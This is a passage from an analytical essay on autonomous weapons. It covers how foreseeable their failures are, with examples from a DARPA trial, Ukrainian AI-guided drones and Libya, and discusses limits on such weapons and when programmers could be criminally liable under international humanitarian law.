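An American trial shows how quickly people can find such a weakness. Paul Scharre tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the sensor so that engineers could train the software. On the seventh day, the Marines had to try to touch the robot without being detected.

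All eight succeeded. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they moved. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The trial is only one anecdote, and Scharre says the result does not show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. The eight attempts also weren't independent, since some Marines worked in pairs. But the weakness reflected the software's training as well as poor technology, because it had learned from people walking and the Marines moved in other ways.

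Whether anyone could have foreseen this failure depends on how narrowly we describe it. Holland Michel is right about the somersaults, since nobody would have written "somersaults for 300 metres" in a hazard analysis. But an engineer who knew that the training data came from six days of walking could have predicted that the software might miss people who crawled or hid their outline. A description is specific enough to be useful if a programmer can act on it, and the team could have acted on "people who aren't walking upright" by asking the Marines to crawl.

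Retraining the software after the trial would have fixed only part of the problem, because the next squad could have thought of another way to avoid detection. In the trial the software only failed to detect soldiers, but a weapon using a network that had learned to treat moving boxes as hidden soldiers could attack civilians carrying boxes.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides more recent evidence, mostly about drones whose targets people choose. In many of these drones, software steers the last part of the flight, so the drone can reach its target even if jamming cuts the operator's signal. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises their success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

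Those figures are estimates, and they are good evidence of a large improvement but much weaker evidence of its size. They don't fit together very well. Going from 10 per cent to 80 would be an eightfold increase, but CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely. It says crews now need one or two drones per target where they once needed eight or nine, which implies an earlier success rate of about 12 per cent and roughly a sixfold improvement. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who all know the subject well, but the manufacturers also want to sell drones.

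A "hit" can also mean different things. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS that its software could engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres per hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says Ukraine's AI drones can't hit moving trucks yet. Both may be right about different drones. An 80 per cent success rate also doesn't show what the other 20 per cent struck, which matters more for civilians.

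In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of the HX-2, an AI-equipped strike drone from the German company Helsing, after problems in front-line tests (European Pravda, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). The report cited a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. Only 25 per cent of the drones took off in one brigade's tests, according to the presentation as reported in BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). The presentation also mentioned mechanical trouble with the catapult and missing AI components.

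In UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues* (2026), Helsing rejects the high failure rate, calls the hit rate in initial flights "encouraging" and says it is too early to draw conclusions. The percentage that took off means little without the number of drones. If one drone out of four took off, the true take-off rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 81 per cent, whereas if 25 out of 100 did, it was probably between 17 and 35 per cent.

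DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes an HX-2 mission near Pokrovsk that its reporter attended. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt because of a problem connecting to the ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but although the crew had chosen a day with a good forecast, clouds made navigation difficult and they aborted the mission. On the next deployment, which the reporter did not attend, the crew hit a truck and recorded it on video.

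Most of the failures in these accounts are ordinary, which is some evidence against the idea that autonomous systems fail mainly in mysterious ways. A drone's designer can foresee that motors, catapults and radio links will fail, and that clouds will block a camera's view of the ground. But the accounts may miss less obvious failures than a drone that doesn't leave its catapult, because an attack on the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines may leave no witness who reports it.

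The crew's commander also told DW that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. This matters less for now because a pilot still has to confirm the target. If Helsing or the army ever removes that step, everyone involved will already know that the drone may dive at a wreck even if people are standing beside it.

Later reports are more favourable to the HX-2. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, writes in October that Ukrainian units increasingly want it. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that two German attack drone variants passed live-fire trials in November. A successful trial on a range can't establish how a drone will perform against Russian jamming.

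A person may also no longer approve every attack. In early 2025, CSIS found that people in the Ukrainian forces still made the decisions to attack, and that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield. The headline of Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda described finding and striking targets as "already without an operator". The headline alone doesn't show how often this happens or who chose the targets.

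### When updates come faster than tests

Ukrainian developers respond to drift by retraining their models often. According to CSIS, they prefer small models trained on small datasets. CSIS reports that these models can be updated quickly and run on cheap chips, and that target recognition needs continuous new data to stay accurate. DW found that the HX-2 crew had a support chat with the manufacturer, Helsing. The company said it was still adapting the drone to front-line conditions, particularly the enemy's constantly changing electronic warfare.

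Fast updates help. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, told DW that Helsing's earlier HF-1 drone also performed poorly at first, but that the company improved it in response to feedback and it has now hit more than 50 per cent of targets around Pokrovsk. Although this is one soldier's figure for one part of the front, it suggests that developers who stay in touch with crews learn about failures they could not have foreseen in Germany.

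The cost is that testers have less time for each version. If they can run *r* realistic, independent trials a day for *d* days and see no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about

3/(*rd*)

Suppose programmers can run ten trials a day, and enemy tactics make each version of the software obsolete after 14 days. Three days of testing before release can show, at best, that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Testing for all 14 days can lower that bound to about 2 per cent, but by then the version is obsolete. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 30 days, and soldiers would receive software designed for the tactics the enemy used a month earlier. More test sites would help, but programmers would still have to choose between testing the software longer and releasing it while it is current.

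Separating the software that changes quickly from the software that identifies targets would reduce the problem. Many urgent updates concern radio links and navigation. If those updates don't change the target-recognition software, its test results remain useful, at least until the enemy changes the appearance of its vehicles. With this separation, developers could release new radio software within days and test new target-recognition software for longer before releasing it.

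Updates can also improve an old weapon's performance enough to make its record misleading. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite technology. These bombs don't select their own targets, but with autonomous weapons too, an estimate of how often jamming defeats the weapon is out of date as soon as either side changes its equipment.

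### The Kargu-2 in Libya

We can learn almost nothing about foresight from the best-known allegation of an autonomous attack on people. The allegation concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone with an explosive charge. A UN report on the Libyan civil war described such drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Citing a UN report on that war, Dawes (2022) writes in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* that autonomous weapons "may have killed human beings for the first time ever".

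A drone that can attack without an operator can also attack under an operator's control, and the wreckage looks the same either way. To establish whether an operator controlled an attack, investigators would need the drone's flight log or a reliable account from the people who launched it.

The alleged targets in Libya included retreating fighters, and a drone that finds and attacks enemy fighters may be working exactly as its programmers intended, even if no person chose the targets. To judge what the programmers could have foreseen, we would need to know what they had told the software to attack, how it performed in tests, whether it hit anyone it shouldn't have, and whether its users kept to the conditions it was designed for. Without this information, anyone who cites Libya as an example of an unforeseeable machine or of reckless programming is guessing.

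### Limiting what a weapon can do

The main reply to Holland Michel is that programmers don't have to predict everything a weapon will do if they can limit the harm it can cause. Some legal proposals would require such limits, though each limit has drawbacks and can fail.

A limit on area keeps the weapon away from places where a mistake would be worst. The drone's battery sets a crude limit, since a drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour for twenty minutes can't get more than about 33 kilometres from its launch point. But a circle of that radius covers some 3,500 square kilometres, which could include several towns. A software boundary can confine the drone to a box of 4 square kilometres, but an enemy tank can then escape by driving out of the box. The boundary is also much easier to defeat than the battery limit because it depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, and false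 satellite signals could lead the drone outside the box while its software still places it inside.

A limit on flight time reduces the number of civilian vehicles at risk per flight without much reducing the number at risk for each tank destroyed. Suppose buses come down a road at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 15 per cent in a twenty-minute flight and 63 per cent in a two-hour flight. But if tanks also arrive at random, the shorter flight is less likely to meet a tank too. The limit is more useful if somebody checks the road just before launch, because a road that is empty now will probably be empty for the next few minutes. Even with a check, the limit fails when traffic appears suddenly, for example when shelling drives families out of a nearby village.

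Restricting a weapon to certain types of target removes the hardest decisions. A weapon that attacks only warships, for example, doesn't have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer. In a land war, though, such a restriction rules out most of the targets that commanders care about. Holland Michel warns in Popular Science that a weapon meant only for machines could still end up targeting people if its data about a building were incomplete. An enemy can also place a genuine target among civilians. If it put a radar on the roof of a block of flats, a weapon designed to attack only radars would still attack it.

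Programmers can also make a weapon refuse to fire when its input looks unfamiliar. For each frame, the software measures how far the image is from anything in the training data, and breaks off the attack if the distance is too great. Unlike a rule against firing in smoke, this check doesn't require anyone to anticipate the particular danger. The Air Force's experimental program showed that the network's own confidence score can't reliably identify unfamiliar images. Cummings also expects AI weapons to handle uncertainty poorly, as self-driving cars do.

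Suppose the check stops 90 per cent of unfamiliar encounters and wrongly stops 5 per cent of familiar ones. The results for 1,000 encounters depend on how far the war has drifted from the training data:

| | Unfamiliar encounters | Unfamiliar encounters that get through | Encounters in which the drone breaks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 3 | about 76 |
| After months of drift | 400 | 40 | 390 |

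At first the check interrupts few encounters. After months of drift, the drone breaks off nearly two-fifths of them, yet the check also misses far more unfamiliar scenes than before. Developers can take the rise in refusals as a sign that the network needs retraining, provided that the drone can report them before it crashes or loses its link.

The check is weakest against deception, because a good decoy looks familiar and so passes it. An enemy can also paint tanks in strange colours so that the drone does not attack them. Missing those tanks is a military failure and not a danger to civilians, but commanders may then want the check switched off, as with the smoke rule.

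Self-deactivation is meant for weapons that never find a target. A drone might disarm its warhead at the end of its flight so that it doesn't become a landmine where it falls. The army still loses the drone, and the enemy may recover it intact. CSIS says that opponents can copy drone hardware within weeks, though encryption slows down copying of the software. Disarming mechanisms also fail. If 1 per cent of them do and 1,000 drones come down without attacking, about 10 live warheads will be left on the ground. A second mechanism that works in a different way, such as a fuse that needs battery power to detonate, could greatly reduce that number, but it would help much less if the same hard landing could break both.

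The simplest limit is on the number of weapons launched, and it does not require predicting the software's errors. A drone with one warhead can make only one attack, however badly it recognises targets. Fifty drones with the same software can make the same mistake fifty times, so a commander could launch two and check the results before sending the rest. The delay gives the enemy time to move, and the check works only if someone can see what the first two hit.

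These limits answer part of Holland Michel's argument. Programmers who can't predict which object a drone will attack may still be able to show that it can't leave a certain valley or attack more than once, and they can test a boundary or a disarming mechanism much more thoroughly than a neural network. But even a single mistaken attack could be terrible if there is a school in that valley. The limits are therefore most reassuring in places without civilians, and someone still has to know that there are none when the drone is used.

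## When foresight makes a programmer criminally responsible

Limits on a weapon reduce the harm its faults can do, but a programmer may still knowingly release it with a fault. To convict that programmer of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove more than Bo's test of control requires. SIPRI (2022), in a report that Bo co-wrote, lists four elements that make an unlawful attack a war crime: conduct by a human being, a serious violation of international humanitarian law, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised way of taking part, such as committing the crime or helping someone else commit it. In 2025, Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so lawyers have to reason from older law and hypothetical cases.

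### A known fault and a bus

Suppose that in tests the imaginary drone mistook 10 of 200 buses with luggage on the roof for armoured vehicles, because a long bundle can look like a gun barrel. The lead programmer reads the results. Retraining the network would take three weeks, and the programmer has the authority to delay the release. The programmer instead approves it on schedule and does not mention buses in the manual. Eight months later, during a war, soldiers launch the drone over a valley road. It dives into a bus with rolled carpets on its roof and kills nine passengers.

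The prosecutor must first identify what the programmer did. Leaving a fault unfixed is an omission, and the states that drafted the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), could not agree on a general rule for punishing omissions. Additional Protocol I does require states to act against grave breaches, its most serious violations, that result from someone failing to do what they had a duty to do. The prosecutor can avoid much of this difficulty by charging the programmer with approving the release, which is an act.

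The two treaties also differ on whether anyone must be hurt. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a crime only if it kills or seriously injures someone, whereas the Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack against civilians even if nobody is harmed. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* treats this difference as unimportant for programmers, because in both cases a prosecutor has to connect code written long before with what the weapon later did. That is right about causation, but the Rome Statute's requirement that the accused "direct" the attack raises a separate problem, since the programmer never aimed the drone at a bus.

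The prosecutor would probably argue that the attack was indiscriminate. Courts have treated some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, including those with weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. SIPRI concludes that nobody can say in the abstract whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time would count as such a weapon. The drone has that error rate only for buses with loaded roofs, so a court could reasonably find that it can distinguish most targets but that this attack was still unlawful.

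### Four tests of causation

Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. Here, it would ask whether the drone would still have struck the bus if the programmer had held the release for three weeks. Investigators can rerun a frozen network, which they cannot do with a soldier's decision. If they have the drone's video, they can run the same frames through the retrained version and see whether the bus still passes the threshold.

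Without the video, they have only error rates. Suppose retraining reduces the error rate on loaded buses from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Even if the old network would also have misclassified every bus that the new one misclassifies, the new one would attack only a tenth of the buses the old one attacked. The chance that retraining would have saved this bus is therefore at least 90 per cent. A court might or might not consider that proof beyond reasonable doubt.

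For frozen software, causation seems easier to prove than SIPRI fears. SIPRI's concern is that nobody can see how an autonomous weapon reaches a decision, but investigators can use a replay to show that the fault made the difference without explaining the weights. However, too many people meet the but-for test, including the company that made the camera lens and the bus driver who left on time, because the attack would not have happened without them.

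Proximate cause limits responsibility to results that were foreseeable. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, uses a test of this kind. The lead programmer easily meets it because the test results warned of this sort of attack, while the lens maker had no such warning. Some German theories instead require that conditions of this type generally produce such effects, but they leave open whose knowledge counts. An outsider would think that releasing a tested weapon doesn't usually lead to an attack on a bus, but someone who has read the bus results would know that it sometimes does.

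Under a third test, harm within the risk, the harm that occurred must be the harm that made the conduct dangerous. If the drone's wing had snapped and the drone had fallen on the bus, the test would not be met, because the programmer's carelessness about luggage would have had nothing to do with the deaths. A lorry carrying drainpipes is a harder case because the result depends on how the risk is described. Hitting the lorry falls outside the risk of "mistaking buses for tanks" but within the risk of "mistaking long loads for gun barrels". The second description is fairer to use against a programmer who saw the pictures, because they show what caused the network's error.

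The last test concerns intervening acts, things that other people do between the release and the deaths. On one theory that Bo describes, what matters is whether the intervening event was chance or whether the accused contributed to it. The table applies all four tests to variations on the case:

| What happened | But for the release, would the bus have survived? | Was the harm foreseeable? | Was it within the risk? | Did someone else's act break the chain? |
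|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers followed a manual that did not mention buses | Very probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| The manual warned about buses, but the operator chose a bus route | Very probably | Less clearly | Yes | Probably |
| The enemy used false satellite signals to lead the drone to the bus | Very probably | Yes, if programmers expected such signals | Yes | Arguably |
| The enemy put a dummy turret on the bus | Probably not, since retraining would not have helped | In general | No | Yes |

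In the second row, a one-sentence warning in the manual shifts most of the responsibility to the operator. This is reasonable if the operator could read the warning and choose another road, but much less reasonable if the warning was on page 300 or every road in the district was a bus route. The third row is the most doubtful. An enemy's deliberate act would often break the chain of causation, but false signals are now so common in war that a programmer who ignores them can hardly claim they were unforeseeable.

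### What the programmer had in mind

Criminal law distinguishes four states of mind, and the same bus could be the victim of any of them:

| State of mind | What the programmer did | ICC | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Added buses to the target class to kill passengers | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knowledge | Wanted to hit only tanks, but was practically certain that the drone would attack buses | Guilty | Guilty |
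| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk to buses and took it without good reason | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Never read the bus results, though a careful programmer would have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The table assumes that the prosecutor has proved everything else. Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a likely harm and accepts it. It is close to recklessness but depends more on the person's attitude to the harm. A programmer who thought "if it hits a bus, so be it" would fit the definition, while one who sincerely trusted that no bus would appear might be merely reckless.

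The ICC's general rule is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". In a 2007 decision in the Lubanga case, ICC judges accepted *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a risk and accepting it, but later chambers rejected that standard and required virtual certainty. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* cites the Katanga case as confirmation of the stricter rule. A lower standard might still apply to attacks on civilians, because scholars debate whether "intentionally", in the Statute's definition of that crime, means the same as intent in Article 30.

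The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view. It held that "wilfully", the mental element Additional Protocol I requires for punishing unlawful attacks, includes recklessness but not negligence. This matters because the lead programmer was probably reckless at most. Bo points out that excluding recklessness and *dolus eventualis* would rule out programmers' criminal responsibility in most expected cases.

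The tribunal has closed, and its rulings do not bind the ICC. But it was interpreting a standard that most states have accepted, and those states have to prosecute grave breaches in their own courts. A national court that follows the tribunal could therefore convict a programmer whom the ICC would acquit. A few states go further and recognize war crimes committed through negligence; *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cites Azerbaijan and the Netherlands.

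The lead programmer could still argue that the risk was justified. Perhaps the army was losing a town, and more people would have died in three weeks without the drone than died because of the fault. A court would have to take that seriously. But urgency doesn't explain why the manual left out the buses, because a warning would have taken five minutes to write. The missing warning is therefore better evidence of recklessness than the failure to retrain.

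### From an error rate to knowledge

A programmer can know that the drone mistakes 5 per cent of loaded buses for armoured vehicles without knowing that it will attack civilians. As with the tractors, the chance of at least one mistaken attack rises with the number of encounters. Unless an operator intervenes, it is 5 per cent for one loaded bus and over 99 per cent for 100. The programmer may not know how many loaded buses the drone will encounter, since that depends on where an army sends it.

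Suppose the customer's plans do show 100 loaded buses, and the programmer reads them. A prosecutor could argue that the programmer has knowledge under Article 30, because he or she is virtually certain that the drone will attack some bus. It shouldn't matter that nobody can say which one, just as it doesn't matter whether someone who leaves a bomb in a market knows who the victims will be.

This argument would make too many people criminally responsible. An air force might plan 10,000 strikes, check every target carefully and still hit the wrong building once in every 1,000 strikes. Its commanders are virtually certain to hit some wrong buildings, about 10 on average, but few people would call them war criminals for that alone.

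The main difference between the air force and the programmer is that the air force took care. A test of knowledge ignores that difference, since both are equally certain that something will go wrong. A test of recklessness takes it into account, because recklessness requires that the risk be unjustified. Recklessness is therefore a better standard for programmers than a broad reading of knowledge, which would also make careful people criminally responsible if their weapons were heavily used.

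Very general foresight proves even less. Crootof argues that a weapon's capacity for unpredictable behaviour should not by itself put a commander on notice of a crime. Otherwise commanders would always be on notice, since human soldiers can also break the law. Likewise, a programmer should not be considered on notice merely for knowing that all complex software has bugs. By contrast, the programmer learned from the 10 buses what would go wrong and what a possible remedy was.

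### Lavender and the 90 per cent check

Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, is a hard case for deciding how to treat a known error rate. It marks people as suspected militants for officers to consider but does not attack anyone, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) class it as a decision-support system in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*.

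In April 2024, the magazine +972 published an account based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved much wider use of the lists. One source, whom Bo quotes, said officers often spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

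The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition. If officers used it that way, a 10 per cent error rate was a reason for those checks and does not indicate a crime.

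If +972's account is right, the result depends on which decision a court examines. Suppose 30 of the 300 names in the sample were wrong. The true share of wrong names would then plausibly be between about 7 and 14 per cent, so anyone who approved a list of 1,000 names on that basis could be virtually certain that dozens were wrong. But an officer who approved one strike would have thought the target nine times more likely to be a militant than not. The knowledge of the person who approved the list looks much more like what Article 30 requires, although the officer is closer to the attack.

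The law of targeting doesn't settle whether a 10 per cent doubt is too much. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but SIPRI notes that lawyers have not agreed how much doubt triggers the presumption. The 90 per cent figure may also measure the wrong thing, because a link to Hamas, which also ran a civil administration, doesn't always make someone a lawful target. The check also gives no information about who else was in the house.

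What Lavender's programmers could foresee depends on what they knew about its use. A team that builds one source of evidence among several has little reason to expect officers to rely on it almost exclusively. It has much more reason if it hears about the 20-second checks and keeps supplying updates. Scharf and Bazzy would hold people liable as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. On the reported facts, that standard fits whoever approved the lists after the check better than it fits the programmers.

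### Code written before the war

Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, the lawyers Bo relies on for her claim about control over specific behaviour, raised a different difficulty in 2014. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but programmers may finish a weapon years before one begins. If the lead programmer approved the drone in peacetime, that decision was not part of an armed conflict.

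Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict. This argument fits drones like those in Ukraine well, because their makers keep adapting them during the fighting. Suppose the war begins in the sixth month, and in the seventh the lead programmer releases an update with better radio code and the same bus fault. The programmer has approved the fault again, this time during the war and with a much better idea of where soldiers will fly the drone. If the update replaces only the radio code, the prosecutor has a weaker case.

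Bo's claim that programmers still control a weapon when it is in use is a less convincing reply, at least at the ICC, where the accused's conduct must take place in the context of the conflict. It is more convincing under the Protocol, because the crime includes the death or injury, which happens during the war. We would not excuse someone whose parcel bomb exploded during a war because they had posted it the day before the war began.

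Another reply is that the programmer assisted a crime. The Rome Statute punishes people who assist a crime, including by providing the means for it, even if they do so long before it happens. But there must be a crime to assist, and soldiers who did not know about the bus fault probably committed none. The Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and the lead programmer wanted only to meet a deadline. Aiding liability applies to a contractor who keeps supplying an army in order to help it attack buses deliberately, but it hardly applies to careless programming.

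Scholars have proposed other routes:

- Zamani describes Paola Gaeta's suggestion that a person could commit a crime through an autonomous weapon as an "unwitting intermediary", if that person had enough control and foresaw the likely result. This avoids the need for a guilty soldier, but not the need for a guilty state of mind.
- Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, considers joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine for people who pursue a common criminal purpose. A team that merely cut corners has no such purpose.

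Ordinary criminal law may be more useful than either of these. Manslaughter does not require a war, and in many countries recklessness is enough. Germany also punishes negligent homicide, which could cover a programmer who never read the test results. A prosecutor would still need jurisdiction over deaths in another country and access to the test record, and governments may be reluctant to grant either.

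### Is there a responsibility gap?

These obstacles lead some critics to conclude that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it, and nobody is guilty. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that programmers would usually escape criminal liability because they might neither intend nor foresee the attack. Commanders would usually escape it too, because they answer for their subordinates only if a subordinate commits a crime, and a machine can't have criminal intent. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban these weapons.

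The argument is strongest when nobody foresaw the failure. It is weaker in the bus case because the lead programmer had the test results and the power to act on them. The obstacles to conviction there are mainly the ICC's narrow reading of intent and the secrecy of test records, and states could change both without banning any weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that foreseeable but unintended injuries may go unpunished, which weakens the law's power to prevent them.

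Scharf and Bazzy propose closing the gap in responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, buyers and operators could all count as commanders. Their approach solves the problem of having no guilty soldier only by assuming that software can take the soldier's place. It would be simpler to ask whether each person took an unjustified risk.

Crootof agrees that there is a gap, but only where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The engineer who never opened the testers' log would fall into this gap, but the lead programmer in the bus case would not. She opposes closing the gap by making negligence a war crime. Fatal accidents are so common in war, she argues, that nearly every commander would become a criminal, and prosecutions would look political or not happen at all. She also thinks it is unjust to punish anyone for a machine's unpredictable acts.

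Crootof's alternative is to hold states liable for "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state must pay compensation. For autonomous weapons the liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. States decide which weapons to buy and how to use them, and they have the money to pay. Crootof thinks they might accept this more readily than criminal blame. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its Aegis combat system mislabelled the aircraft as a fighter. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault.

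This plan faces two serious objections. The first, from Human Rights Watch, is that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither condemns nor deters the people responsible. The second is that lawyers and states disagree on what counts as a violation. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) shows that lawyers are divided on whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. The United States has said that unintended harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland has said that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons even when these result from malfunctions. If the American view is right, strict liability would not cover the accidents it was meant for unless a new agreement extended it to them.

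Even so, state liability is the better remedy for failures that no individual could reasonably have prevented. It would compensate the families on the bus without making them identify a guilty programmer, and it would give governments a financial reason to test. Someone who knew about the buses and said nothing should still be punished.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, doubts that the accountability gap from autonomous weapons is a special problem. Human soldiers also attack civilians by mistake, and a soldier who genuinely believed that a car was an enemy tank has not committed a war crime. According to Bo, Heller argues that the gap matters only if it is "larger" than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines should misidentify fewer targets.

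"Larger" can mean a greater number of attacks for which nobody answers, or a greater share. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles in a year, and a prosecutor could prove a crime in 10 of those cases. Autonomous weapons then replace the soldiers and wrongly attack 40, with no provable crimes. The number of attacks for which nobody answers falls from 90 to 40, but their share rises from 90 to 100 per cent. Civilians would be much safer and would probably care more about the number than the share, but the people who build and use the weapons would have less to fear from the law.

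Bo replies mainly that the comparison treats people and machines separately, although armed forces use them together. Programmers' assumptions shape what the software recommends, and the software shapes what officers decide, so many errors are attributable to both people and machines. She also notes the lack of statistics on human errors to compare with the machines' errors. That lack is a reason to collect the figures, and the Maven test, in which soldiers recognised tanks more often than the software did, suggests that armed forces can.

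Her most persuasive point is that the existing gap is not inevitable. Calling something a "mistake" can hide the earlier failures that led to it. There may have been no earlier sign of a soldier's honest misjudgement on a dark road, but the bus fault was in a file for eight months. Heller's comparison is a reason to excuse errors that nobody could have found, but not one that a programmer found and left in thousands of identical drones.

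### The incentive not to know

Punishing recklessness but not negligence could lead a cynical manager to have the team test less, or at least write less down. The bus test is the prosecutor's best evidence against the lead programmer, who would have been safer from prosecution without it.

The law on commanders already has this weakness. According to Human Rights Watch, commanders have no duty to investigate until they receive information that is "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". This makes some sense for commanders, who usually receive alarming information without looking for it, but less for programmers, who largely decide whether such information will exist at all.

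A duty to test would remove most of the advantage of ignorance:

| What the programmer does | If the law punishes only recklessness | If there is also a duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the bus test | Usually escapes, even if a bus is hit | Liable for skipping it, even if no bus is hit |
| Finds the fault and hides it | Liable if a bus is hit | Liable for hiding it, and for more if a bus is hit |
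| Finds the fault and fixes or reports it | Usually escapes | Usually escapes, with a test record that proves care |

The penalty for skipping a test has to apply even when nobody dies. Otherwise a programmer could skip it, reasoning that most faults never hurt anyone. National law could make skipping a test a lesser offence than a war crime, and a purchasing contract could impose a fine. The Pentagon's directive already requires testing, so a US prosecutor or auditor would at least have a standard to compare with what the programmer did.

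Skipping a required test could also help to prove recklessness. SIPRI explains that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself but can help to show that a commander intended to attack civilians. Similarly, a programmer who removed buses from the test plan after a colleague raised them would find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk. Common-law courts often treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it. But a programmer who never thought of buses may only have failed to imagine the risk.

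A team could meet a duty to test with a poor test, such as photographing 200 empty buses on a clear day and reporting a perfect score. Someone outside the team should therefore choose some of the conditions, which is harder when testing offices are losing staff. The law could also protect people who promptly report their own faults, as American aviation regulators often do for pilots. The government contractor defence, which Raytheon could have used against Akiko White's suit, similarly rewards disclosure. But protection for self-reporting should cover only the report. If the lead programmer reports the bus fault and then approves the release anyway, the report is still evidence of what the programmer knew.

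## How control is divided between programmers, commanders and states

Programmers don't know the particular place where an autonomous weapon will be used, and the officer who launches it usually knows that place but not the software. A programmer who reports a fault therefore hasn't finished the job until that officer hears about it. The state decides what programmers and officers must tell each other, and whether to field the weapon at all. Lawyers disagree about whether programmers' work counts as human control or only as preparation for control that someone else must exercise.

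### Decisions made in advance

Tim McFarland, one of the lawyers Bo relies on, argues that software carries out decisions that people made earlier, and so doesn't take decisions away from them. When the imaginary drone dives at a tank, it follows the weights, threshold and rules that its programmers set, within the area and time that a commander chose. On this account, autonomy changes which people make the decisions and when they make them.

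McFarland is right that a frozen network has no aims of its own, and saying that a drone "chose" a bus can obscure the role of the person who set its threshold. His critics object that some legal judgements depend on the circumstances of a particular attack, so whoever makes them must know those circumstances. Proportionality is the clearest case, because the expected harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes.

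### Launched at noon

Suppose a larger version of the drone can circle for two hours. At noon, scouts report that a crossroads on an enemy supply route is empty, and a commander launches the drone to attack any armoured vehicle that appears there before two o'clock. At one o'clock, shelling a few kilometres away drives refugees onto the road. An enemy troop carrier is moving slowly among them when the software gives it a score of 0.93.

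On McFarland's account, the commander and the programmers have already decided on this attack, but they were expecting an empty road. Suppose the planners put the chance of a crowd at the crossroads during an attack at 2 per cent, and expected an attack in a crowd to kill 20 civilians. The expected harm at noon was 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 deaths, but at one o'clock, with a crowd there, it is 20 deaths, fifty times as many. A commander could reasonably accept 0.4 expected deaths in an attack on a troop carrier and refuse 20.

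Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching and the software can't recognise a crowd, nobody will know that the harm would be excessive, so the duty won't protect the civilians. Gunners can't recall a shell either, as McFarland could reply, but a shell lands within a minute or so. If the 2 per cent chance of a crowd arriving is spread evenly over two hours, the chance in any one minute is about 1 in 6,000. The longer the gap between launch and strike, the less anyone can know at launch about who the strike will endanger.

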